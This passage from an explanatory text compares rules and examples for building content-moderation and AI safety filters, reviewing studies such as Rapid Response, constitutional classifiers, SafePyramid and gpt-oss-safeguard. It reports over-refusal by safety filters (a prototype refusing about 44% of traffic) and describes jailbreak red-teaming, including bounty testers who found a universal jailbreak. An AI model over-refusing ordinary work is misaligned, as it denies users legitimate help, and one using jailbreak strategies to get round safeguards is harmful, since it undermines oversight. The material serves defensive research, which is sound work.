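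Bateni suggests that the models had already learned a notion of hate speech in training and that an explicit definition may conflict with it. An earlier study of somewhat larger models also got its best HateCheck scores without a definition, and it suggests that HateCheck may have been in one model's training data. In either case, a definition would have added little. A model is less likely to already know the marketplace's exception for pool heating, so a written rule might help more there.

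Across all the prompts, the models flagged 32.4% of the non-hateful sentences and missed only 4.1% of the hateful ones. They correctly classified just 22.8% of sentences that abused an individual for reasons unrelated to a protected group, and 38.5% of those that quoted hateful speech to condemn it. A definition that limits hate speech to protected groups excludes the first kind of sentence, but the models didn't reliably apply it.

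### Finding examples for each message

The examples most similar to the new sentence worked best for every model, with or without a definition, and raised macro F1 by up to 14.5 points over a prompt with no examples. A program embeds the new sentence and all the others, then selects the four hateful and four non-hateful sentences with the highest cosine similarity to it. A simple vote among their labels would always tie, so the model has to use the content of the examples.

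Much of the gain is due to the test set. Many HateCheck sentences come from templates, and Bateni drew the examples from the same set as the test sentences. For "I hate women", the program could retrieve "I despise women" as a hateful example and "Let me be clear: I don't hate women" as a non-hateful one. A marketplace would rarely have examples that match a new message so closely.

Google has applied the approach to advertisements. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system inspired by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Along with labels, the system gives the model reasoning information to help it classify ads. Li and colleagues report that the system can enforce a policy against a new pattern of violations within days, and that it memorizes and generalizes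 better than models that store what they learned in their weights or that only compare inputs with stored examples.

The marketplace could keep thousands of past decisions in this way and show the model eight at a time. The program will probably retrieve genuine checkout messages for the fraudster's payment link with one wrong letter. A distance filter would count the link's similarity to those messages as evidence that it is safe. A language model can compare the two addresses because both are in its prompt, and it is more likely to do so if the prompt includes a written rule requiring it.

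Retrieval still depends on the embedding to find relevant examples. The first time a host writes about ski storage, the program will return the four nearest flagged messages even if none of them is relevant, and their labels may make the model more likely to flag the new message. The designer can set a minimum similarity so that the prompt contains fewer examples when good ones don't exist.

### How many examples, and what surrounds them

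More examples don't always help. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks images against a written policy. To add a category, such as gambling or alcohol, a designer writes a definition and a few examples in words instead of collecting harmful pictures. They tested between 0 and 10 examples, and the version with 8 billion weights generally improved up to four but got worse with too many.

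Four was the best number only for that model. The number of examples made little difference to the performance of GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, two general-purpose models, and a SafeVision model with 2 billion weights did poorly throughout. Xu and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion version focused too much on the examples when there were many, though the experiment didn't test this. The 8-billion version also did better when each example came with a detailed explanation than when it gave only the category's name. An explanation indicates which features of a case are relevant, as a judge's reasons do.

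The effect of examples can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested two short instructions for chatbots. The role prompt began by telling the model that it was a safe and helpful assistant, and the task prompt began by stating that its task was to give safe and helpful responses. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then added three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France and its answer. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to jailbreak versions of 520 harmful requests, as judged by another language model:

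| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt with examples | Task prompt | Task prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 93.1 | 97.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6 | 95.2 | 96.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.4 | 72.5 |

The study reports that the examples improved the role prompt by an average of 2.0 percentage points and weakened the task prompt by 6.6. The 6.6-point loss is the average of all five models, but the 2.0-point gain matches the average of only the three that improved. The average gain for the role prompt across all five is 0.1 points. One model's drop of 21.2 points accounts for much of the loss with the task prompt, and the other four lost about 3 points on average. Across all four test sets, the average change was −0.6 points for the role prompt and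 −3.0 for the task prompt, with wide variation for both.

Language models distribute a fixed total of attention over the text in a prompt, so adding examples leaves less for the instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that this dilutes a task prompt, while examples of good behavior reinforce a role. A weakness of this explanation is that the role prompt is about as long and loses attention in the same way. The study also used only one wording of each prompt. Its results are a good reason to test a prompt again after adding examples, but weak evidence for choosing roles over tasks. The exchange about France doesn't illustrate a boundary, so we can learn little from the results about examples that do.

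### Three ways for people to build a filter

These experiments start with examples and definitions that researchers have already written. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people without programming experience could express their own preferences. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, imagined that they had posted popular YouTube videos about gun control and wanted to filter the comments. Each participant first labeled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", and these labeled comments later served as a personal test set. On average, participants marked 35 for removal.

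They then built a filter in each of three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labeling examples.** Participants labeled comments, and a simple classifier learned from the embeddings. The program chose the comments it was least certain about for them to label next.
- **Writing rules.** Participants listed words and phrases that a comment had to include or exclude. The program suggested similar phrases and could catch spelling variants.
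- **Prompting.** Participants described unwanted comments to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could add positive and negative examples.

The prompted filters found the most unwanted comments. Their recall was 0.205 higher than the labeling filters' and 0.232 higher than the rules', which is about seven and eight more of the 35 comments, respectively. Precision was 0.097 higher for rules than for labeling, and prompting did not differ significantly from either. Accuracy was almost the same for all three methods, which implies that prompting made about as many additional mistaken removals as additional correct ones.

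Prompting was also fast. On average, participants came within 5% of their best F1 score in five minutes and looked at 53 comments while building the filter, compared with 133 for labeling and 127 for rules. After the first five minutes, they made little progress. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments, which they found less demanding than narrowing the existing ones, and precision stopped improving.

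Which method felt easiest depended on what participants already knew about their preferences. Labeling suited those who recognized unwanted comments when they saw them but couldn't describe them. They also rated it the least mentally demanding and least frustrating. Writing rules was easiest for a specific subject. One participant said a short list of words would be enough to avoid news of a distressing event, such as a bombing. Prompting suited people with a clear but general preference, such as removing hate speech. For them, labeling was indirect, and one participant who wanted to remove calls for violence couldn't find enough examples to label. Another worried that if all the removed comments happened to mention Texas, the classifier would learn to remove comments about Texas.

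Participants often mixed the methods. When they couldn't describe a distinction, many pasted misclassified comments into their prompts as examples, and four participants included more than five examples. Others wrote prompts that resembled keyword rules. The pasted examples didn't always work, and one participant complained that GPT-4 still allowed a comment copied into the prompt. A distance filter that had stored the comment would have caught it. Participants had no significant overall preference among the three methods.

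The results aren't a direct comparison of examples and rules, because each method used different software. The "rules" were only word lists, and a description written for GPT-4 is also a rule. The labeling system might have done better with a stronger model. The study is better evidence that people who can recognize an unwanted comment don't necessarily know how to describe it, and that many who start with a description eventually turn to examples.

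### Policies that a model reads when it is used

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built specifically to apply written policies, which developers can download and run themselves. The models take a policy and some content as input, reason about how the policy applies, and return a decision and their reasoning. OpenAI contrasts them with conventional safety classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people labeled under a policy. Such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labels.

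As with any prompt, the designer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends the approach for new harms, nuanced subjects, and cases where developers have too few samples to train a good classifier. The model's visible reasoning may also help the designer find ambiguous sentences in the policy.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that a model that reasons about every message is slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version of the model reviews. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the computing power in some recent launches.

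Writing the policy is a further difficulty. OpenAI says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. Its *Teen Safety Policy Pack* offers ready-made policies, in which labels and examples serve as the framework for the model's decisions. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of course notes on the models, describes a policy layout with four parts, including short borderline examples with both labels. A policy for the marketplace might read:

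- **Instruction:** Label the message FLAG or ALLOW.
- **Definition:** A payment is compulsory if the tenant cannot complete the stay without making it.
- **Criteria:** Flag requests for compulsory payments outside the checkout. Allow optional extras that the host collects in person.
- **Examples:** "The cleaner takes $60 in cash when you check out." FLAG. "Pool heating is optional. If you want it, give the caretaker $20 in cash." ALLOW.

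The two example messages show how to apply the word "compulsory" to small cash payments, which a model might otherwise treat alike. The criteria make clear that the difference between $60 and $20 is irrelevant, which the examples alone would have left open.

### When rules interact

Applying several policies at once is harder. According to OpenAI's technical report, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger of the two models, got every label right on only 46.3% of inputs when given multiple policies. The general-purpose model it was built from did so on 32.5%, so the special training helped.

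In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how performance changes when rules depend on one another. Their test contains 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, each paired with three policies. The simplest policy has about 16 rules that a model can check separately. The next adds exceptions, which can cancel a violation, and conditions, which can create one. For example, the marketplace might copy Airbnb's exemption for certain hosts who use connected software, but apply it only if the listing displays the fee. A model would then have to check the exemption and its condition before deciding that the host had broken the basic rule. The hardest policies are structured similarly but use invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

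The model had to name exactly the rules that the chatbot had broken. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models on the whole policy and six on one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organized. Three models, including the two in the table, took both tests. The table shows the percentage of conversations for which the full set of broken rules was correct:

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
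|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16.1 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| Invented concepts | 33.0 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result when the models read the whole policy. Scores were low partly because a model had to judge every rule correctly. A model that judged each of 29 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only 41% of conversations. A filter may also only need to detect whether the chatbot broke any rule. But the strict standard doesn't fully explain gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's low scores. With exceptions and conditions, it misjudged 52.3% of the rules that it named or should have named, compared with 15.3% for GPT-5.5.

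Checking one rule at a time raised the model's score from 2.0% to 42.3%, which suggests that its main difficulty was combining the rules. However, checking each rule separately costs more, and the test makers had already done some of the work by selecting the relevant context. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, particularly with invented concepts, but neither approach made any model reliable on the hardest policies.

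Many of the mistakes came from superficial resemblance. Models matched words in a rule to words in the conversation without accounting for who had said them or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. The small models in the Delft study similarly flagged people for quoting hate speech to condemn it. When a rule had exceptions, models often applied one because of a single phrase that seemed to trigger it, despite other details that ruled it out. A written rule therefore doesn't prevent a system from judging by similarity. People with a rule on paper also sometimes misclassified animals that looked like ones they had seen before.

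SafePyramid's policies contain only rules, so the test doesn't show whether borderline examples would have prevented these mistakes. It also has no human baseline. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote, though experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they reviewed.

### Principles with sample conversations

OpenAI's Model Spec combines rules and examples on a larger scale by attaching sample conversations to some of its principles. In one sample from the first version, from May 2024, the model refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. The user then claims to own a small shop and asks which methods to watch for, and the model answers. Both requests are about the same subject, so the pair indicates that the stated purpose matters. It doesn't show how plausible that purpose has to be, so the accompanying text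 has to address that.

The October 2026 revision has five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, where OpenAI had relied on examples. OpenAI is now exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

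## Turning a handful of cases into a trained classifier

Small classifiers that screen content for slower models that read a policy usually need thousands of labeled examples, but a marketplace that has just spotted a new trick may have only one. Developers can have a language model write the rest, either as variants of an observed case or as examples that fit written category descriptions.

### From one case to a thousand variants

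Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from observed jailbreaks. They assume that developers will never block every jailbreak in advance, and measure how well a filter can block others of the same kind once somebody has spotted one. Their main procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the observed jailbreak and briefly summarizes its strategy.
2. The model writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over many requests.
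3. A program labels the variants "flag" and adds an equal number of ordinary prompts labeled "allow".
4. The program continues training an existing safety classifier on this collection.
5. It adjusts the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as many ordinary prompts as before.

The first two steps are an instance of proliferation, which means using a language model to generate many variants of a few observed cases.

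The summary in step 1 is a rule, and the variants depend on it. Suppose the marketplace has one case, "The booking page is down, so my agent will email you a payment link." A model could summarize the trick as "invents a technical fault to move the payment elsewhere" or as "has a third party send a payment link". The first summary might lead to "Card payments aren't working this week, so please transfer the rent directly." The second might lead to "My accountant sends all our guests an invoice with a link." A filter trained only on variants of the first summary could easily allow the accountant's invoice. Both summaries fit the observed message, so the choice between them comes from the model. A thousand variants therefore contain one observation and many of the model's assumptions about what matters in it.

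Peng and colleagues tested the approach on six jailbreak strategies and an altered version of each, which represented an attacker adapting an old trick to a new defense. The tests used different harmful requests from the training examples, so a filter could not work just by memorizing requests. After the filter was given one example of each strategy, attacks of the same type succeeded 99.6% less often and altered versions 93.6% less often, averaged over three chatbots. If 500 of 1,000 attacks had succeeded before, these reductions would leave 2 successes for the same type and 32 for the altered versions.

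They compared this trained filter with four other ways of using the same observed cases and variants:

| Method | What it does with the cases and variants | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained filter | Continues training a safety classifier on them | Largest reduction in both tests and smallest increase in refusals |
| Pattern-matching rules | A model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one | More than a 15-fold reduction on the same type, but much weaker on altered versions |
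| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on their embeddings | Also lost much of its effect on altered versions |
| Examples in the prompt | Gives the safety classifier the five most similar ones with each new prompt | Carried over to altered versions better than patterns or embeddings |
| Added reminder | A model writes a safety reminder that the system attaches to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered versions than on the original type |

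The pattern-matching rules provide the closest comparison here between rules and examples. A model wrote each pattern, checked that it matched the jailbreak and no known ordinary prompt, and revised it up to five times if it failed. The patterns worked well until the wording changed. Like banned-word lists, they match characters rather than meaning, so their failure is weak evidence against rules in general.

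Without the variants, 12% of attacks on the trained filter succeeded on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The filter without variants had trained on the observed jailbreaks, repeated until the collection was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples and not from longer training. More variants roughly halved the success rate against the pattern-matching rules and the embedding classifier, but barely lowered it against the added reminder.

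Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the trained filter's low refusal rate may partly reflect its familiarity with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They took both the ordinary training prompts and the ordinary test prompts from that collection.

Some variants were also poor examples. One was supposed to request instructions for something dangerous but asked how to build a community emergency alarm from household items. It still had the form of the original attack, so labeling it "flag" may have done little harm. In the marketplace, a similar mistake could produce the message "The booking page was down this morning, but it's working now, so please pay there." A filter trained to flag that message would learn to block honest hosts.

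*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) applies case-by-case retraining to a production filter, which went through six rounds as new threats appeared. On one new category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the filter's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attack methods that were not in its training data. A competing filter scored only 18.80 on the territorial category because it learns only from inputs its detector flags as unusual, and these looked ordinary. As in the Rapid Response experiments, retraining of this kind depends on somebody noticing the first case. Peng and colleagues add that noticing it may be too late if a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

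### From written categories to labeled examples

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the written specification a constitution. It lists categories of harmful content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The training data come from these categories in several stages:

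1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to them.
3. Another model, following a prompt, removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. A program varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. The developers add a large set of ordinary requests and responses to reduce false positives.

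For the marketplace, a harmful category might be "asking for a compulsory payment outside the checkout" and a harmless one "offering an optional extra that the guest pays for in person". The model would write hundreds of messages for each, and every message would take its label from its category, so no moderator would need to find or label real messages first. If the site later changed its policy, it could edit the list of categories and generate new messages instead of relabeling old ones by hand.

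Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for the chatbot's responses. After each token the chatbot writes, the response classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the estimate crosses a threshold.

In training, each estimate receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For a harmful response, the penalty is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The program adds up the penalties for all the tokens, then adds a weighted penalty for failing to predict the text itself, which helps keep the classifier from fitting the labels too narrowly. It adjusts the classifier's weights to make the total as small as possible.

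The system can't restore a response after stopping it. If successive estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the response stops at 0.7, and the user never sees the text that brought the estimate back down. During training, the program therefore gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through. Using the highest estimate from the beginning would make training less stable, because only one token in each response would then determine how the weights change.

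### From 44% to 0.38%

The prototype was very hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. In a bounty program, 183 active participants spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten of the program's questions, even when the graders accepted half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

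Sharma and colleagues then trained a version with more harmless categories, more training data, more kinds of variation and new thresholds. It stopped more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. Computing costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the study, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

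The fall from 44% to 0.38% overstates the effect of better training, because the later version covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the resulting classifier wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. That rate is still far below 44%, but it is more than four times 0.38%.

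Anthropic also tested the later version publicly in February 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it over a week. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic did not update the filter during the test.

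### Why not put the examples in a prompt?

A designer with a good set of examples could skip the training and show some of them to a capable model instead. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving between 2 and 32 examples to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the Claude 3.5 Haiku from which they had trained their classifiers.

The researchers first had Sonnet classify training examples using only written instructions, and kept the ones it got wrong. From these, they randomly selected examples shorter than 1,000 tokens. They alternated harmful and harmless examples in equal numbers, as in the Delft hate-speech study.

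Sonnet generally caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false positives when its prompt contained more examples. This benefit continued up to 32 examples, whereas SafeVision's larger model had done worse when its prompt contained too many. The trained classifiers performed better than the prompted Sonnet, even though they used a smaller model. They could also check a response as the chatbot wrote it, which the prompted version could not readily do. Adding examples to a prompt makes it longer, so it takes more computing power to process.

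This comparison is useful to someone choosing a product but doesn't isolate the effect of training. The classifiers learned from the whole synthetic collection, while Sonnet received at most 32 examples from it. Sharma and colleagues also found that their classifiers improved with more training data, so some of the advantage probably came from the number of examples. A fairer test would be to train Haiku on the same 32 examples.

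The selection procedure may also have made the examples unusually informative, because Sonnet's classification of each one differed from its label. An example that Sonnet already classified correctly would have changed little. However, some of those labels may have been wrong, and a prompt made entirely of disputed cases would contain more wrong labels than a random selection.

### The 2026 system

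*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) kept the method of generating training data from a constitution but changed how the classifiers work together. The earlier system could miss a harmful exchange if the prompt and the response each looked harmless on its own. The new system reads the response together with the prompt, which made it harder to evade but increased the compute it needs by half.

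To reduce computation, the final system checks traffic in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot has already computed while processing the text, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate trained classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. A false alarm from the probe alone doesn't cause a refusal, so the designer can set it to escalate exchanges that are only slightly suspicious.

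The probe also has a different training objective. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the ordinary penalty is smallest when the classifier gives that paragraph a score of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can give the opening a low score with little penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, which prevents one odd word from triggering the filter.

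The table compares the final system with three earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
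| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design's clearest gain is its lower cost. It needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

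Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the earlier figure of 0.38%. In the newer study's own measurements, the earlier design refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The average over all traffic can also be low even when refusals are frequent in one subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives.

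The final system is probably more secure than the earlier one, but this is not certain. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier one. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and equally skilled, which they were not.

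### A few hundred cases and a policy

Researchers at Meta have tried to get more out of a small number of real cases instead of generating synthetic ones. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put the written policy in the model's prompt, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard, and used labeled cases to train the model to apply that policy.

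Ordinary supervised training adjusts a model's weights toward the correct label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same case, and a program makes the better ones more likely. Liu and colleagues score each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model classifies the cleaner's message four times and is right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about the label from that case.

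On three of Meta's moderation tasks, reinforcement learning with between 200 and 661 cases often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. On one task, Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 cases six times and found 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for the cases the model always got right. The formula makes this plausible, since a label can affect training only when the model's answers to a case differ. Finding these cases doesn't require labels, so a platform could in principle find them first and pay experts to label only those. However, the experiment selected from cases that already had labels and covered only one task.

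A few hundred examples are probably enough because the model already has much of the ability it needs. On one task, reinforcement learning after supervised training raised the share of correct first answers from 72% to 82%. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to the model more consistently choosing correct answers that it could already produce some of the time. If so, the examples select among ways of applying the policy that the model has learned elsewhere. With an unfamiliar policy, 61 cases might achieve much less.

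When Liu and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became empty remarks followed by a verdict. They added rewards for format, for length and for reasoning that followed a written checklist, using another model or human annotations to judge the reasoning. On one task, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.61 for another, though the margins of error were wide. They added the checklist, which is another set of rules, because the labels alone didn't show the model how to reach them.

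### What the generating model adds

Each of these methods combines rules and examples. Rapid Response turns a case into a summary and then into variants. Constitutional classifiers turn categories into examples, and Anthropic revises the categories when tests reveal weaknesses. At Meta, policy makers label a few hundred representative cases to set the standard before expert reviewers label more. *BARRED* (2026) generates all of its training data from a policy and a few unlabeled examples. *Fence* (2026) generates deliberately difficult examples to train small filters for arbitrary policies.

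A more important difference is who writes the rule. People write a constitution, and other people can read it and object to it. In Rapid Response, a language model writes the summary as an intermediate step, and the filter can start blocking messages before anyone has read it. The marketplace could easily have a moderator read the summary first. One sentence about "a technical fault" takes less time to read than a thousand variants, and it might be enough for the moderator to notice that the accountant's invoice is missing.

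Even a carefully written constitution leaves some cases for the generating model to decide. Suppose the marketplace's harmful category is "luring tenants into paying elsewhere" and its harmless one is "small local fees". When asked for examples of small local fees, one model might include the cleaner's $60, while another might leave it out because it looks like a way around the checkout. Filters trained on the two sets of examples would treat the message differently, although the written categories were the same. If this happens often, the filter will reflect the generating model's own idea of harm in the cases the constitution leaves open, and the author may never find out.

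Several observations fit this account. Sharma and colleagues had a model write attacks and "benign" requests on sensitive subjects, but left this material out of the later version's training data because the benign requests were too close to the harmful categories. The model's boundary between benign and harmful requests differed from the constitution's. Even models trained never to refuse sometimes produced refusals or irrelevant text, which made the classifiers worse unless someone removed it. *BARRED* identifies mistaken model-written labels and a lack of variety as the two main problems with training a filter entirely on synthetic data.

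Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model's existing ideas of harm can interfere with a written definition. They trained three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as classifiers on the same data. The version that had learned only to predict text performed best. A version with additional training to be helpful, honest and harmless did worse, and the researchers suggest that its broader idea of harm conflicted with the narrower one in the constitution. A third version, with additional training to be helpful even when that meant being harmful, also did worse than the first. That result weakens their explanation, because training a model to comply with harmful requests should have reduced the conflict. Perhaps any additional training makes a model harder to adapt. The experiment didn't vary the model that wrote the examples.

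Peng and colleagues varied the model that wrote the examples, from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. Going from the weakest to the strongest reduced successful attacks on the trained filter by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady, and made little difference to the other four methods. The choice of generating model can therefore matter, but the gain may have come from greater ability rather than from any difference in how the models classify harm. The test requests were also blatantly harmful, so models that classify borderline cases very differently would probably classify these the same way.

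The evidence therefore shows that generating models introduce errors and omissions into training data, but not yet that they consistently fill gaps with their own idea of harm. A direct test would give two models the same constitution, train a filter on each model's examples, and compare the filters on cases the constitution doesn't mention. If both filters treated the cleaner's $60 alike, the written categories might determine more of the filters' behavior than they seem to, or the two models might share assumptions.

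## How the choice of examples shifts the boundary

A designer can move a filter's boundary by choosing different messages to label, without mislabeling any of them. In the marketplace's one-number example, a moderator rated messages by how openly they mention payment, flagged the ones at 1 and 9, and allowed the ones at 4 and 5. The exemplar model then flagged a new message at 2, "Call me about the arrangements before you reserve," with a probability of 0.67.

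Suppose the moderator also labels "Message me here before you book if any of the fees are unclear," which scores 3, and allows it. Only the allowed side of the formula changes:

S_allow = exp(−1) + exp(−2) + exp(−3) ≈ 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.553

P(flag) = 0.369 / (0.369 + 0.553) ≈ 0.40

The message at 2 now probably gets through. Other changes to the examples have different effects in the same model:

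| Labeled messages | Scores the model tends to flag | Probability of flagging the message at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original four | Below 2.35 and above 7.15 | 0.67 |
| Add an allowed message at 3 | Below 1.80 and above 7.20 | 0.40 |
| Add a second allowed message at 5 | Below 2.23 and above 7.43 | 0.61 |
| Store ten copies of each allowed message | Below 1.19 and above 8.31 | 0.17 |
| Remove the flagged message at 1 | Above 7.16 | 0.005 |

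An example mostly moves the part of the boundary nearest to it. The allowed message at 3 lowers the first cutoff by 0.55, from 2.35 to 1.80, and hardly changes the second. Another routine message at 5 lowers the first cutoff by only 0.12. Whether 1.80 is a better cutoff than 2.35 depends on what the host at 2 intends. If the host plans to ask for a bank transfer over the phone, a correctly labeled example has caused a miss.

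### Near misses

The message at 3 is a near miss. Like the lure at 1, which begins "Text me before you book", it invites the tenant to get in touch before booking, but it keeps the conversation on the site. The term "near miss" comes from Patrick Winston, whose 1970 program at MIT learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks.

Winston's program first received an arch, with one block lying across two upright ones. It stored the whole description because it could not yet determine which details mattered. The teacher then showed it the same blocks with the uprights touching and labeled this "not an arch." Only one important detail had changed, so the program recorded that the uprights must not touch. From a second near miss, with the top block on the ground, it learned that the uprights must support the top. From a genuine arch with a wedge on top, it learned that the top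 need not be a brick. If the teacher had used a toy car as the counterexample, the program would have found dozens of differences and could not have determined which one disqualified the car.

This works only if the teacher already knows which differences matter. Goldman and Kearns's teacher, who places a non-member just outside each face of a box, also has this knowledge. A marketplace designer who has never thought about cleaning fees can't supply a near miss that involves them.

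Researchers later built near misses for language classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a family of filters from Astroware AI, summarizes two studies from 2020. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues revised texts to change the correct label while keeping most of the wording. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Matt Gardner and colleagues made similar small changes to test cases to check whether a system changes its answer when it should.

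Paired tests are useful because ordinary accuracy can hide a shortcut. Suppose a filter flags every message that mentions a deposit. If 90% of the test messages about deposits are scams, the filter looks good. On pairs such as "Pay the deposit by bank transfer" and "Pay the deposit on the booking page", it flags both messages and gets only one right, so a score that counts only fully correct pairs would be zero.

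Astroware AI builds its training data from such pairs. For every narrow category of harmful request, a language model writes a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. Arson, for example, shares words such as "accelerant" with fire investigation. Each counterpart has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as journalism, law or history. The smaller filter, which has 0.8 billion weights, wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of safe prompts and missed an average of 9.5% of unsafe ones across seven tests. Its average F1 score was higher than those of the other open filters in the comparison, some of which were over 30 times larger. However, those filters were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the pairs.

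Pairs of images gave a smaller benefit. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used an image editor to change only the part of a picture that broke a rule, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A filter trained with the edited pairs averaged 49.4 across five policies, compared with 45.6 when trained the same way without them. The model had scored 48.7 before this training, so training with the pairs raised its score by only 0.7 points, while training without them lowered it.

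A near miss can also be too close to the boundary. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that model-written "benign" requests made the training data noisier, and they later left them out. Mistakes are more likely near the boundary, where people and models disagree about labels, and they also do more damage there. If the marketplace's moderator wrongly allowed a lure at 2, the exemplar model's first cutoff would fall from 2.35 to 1.42, and other evasive lures would also get through. Astroware AI tries to avoid this problem by telling the generating model to leave operational detail out of the harmless counterpart. It also checks that the laws, cases and agencies in the counterparts are real, and during development it found errors in about 3% of citations.

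### Blatant cases and missing varieties

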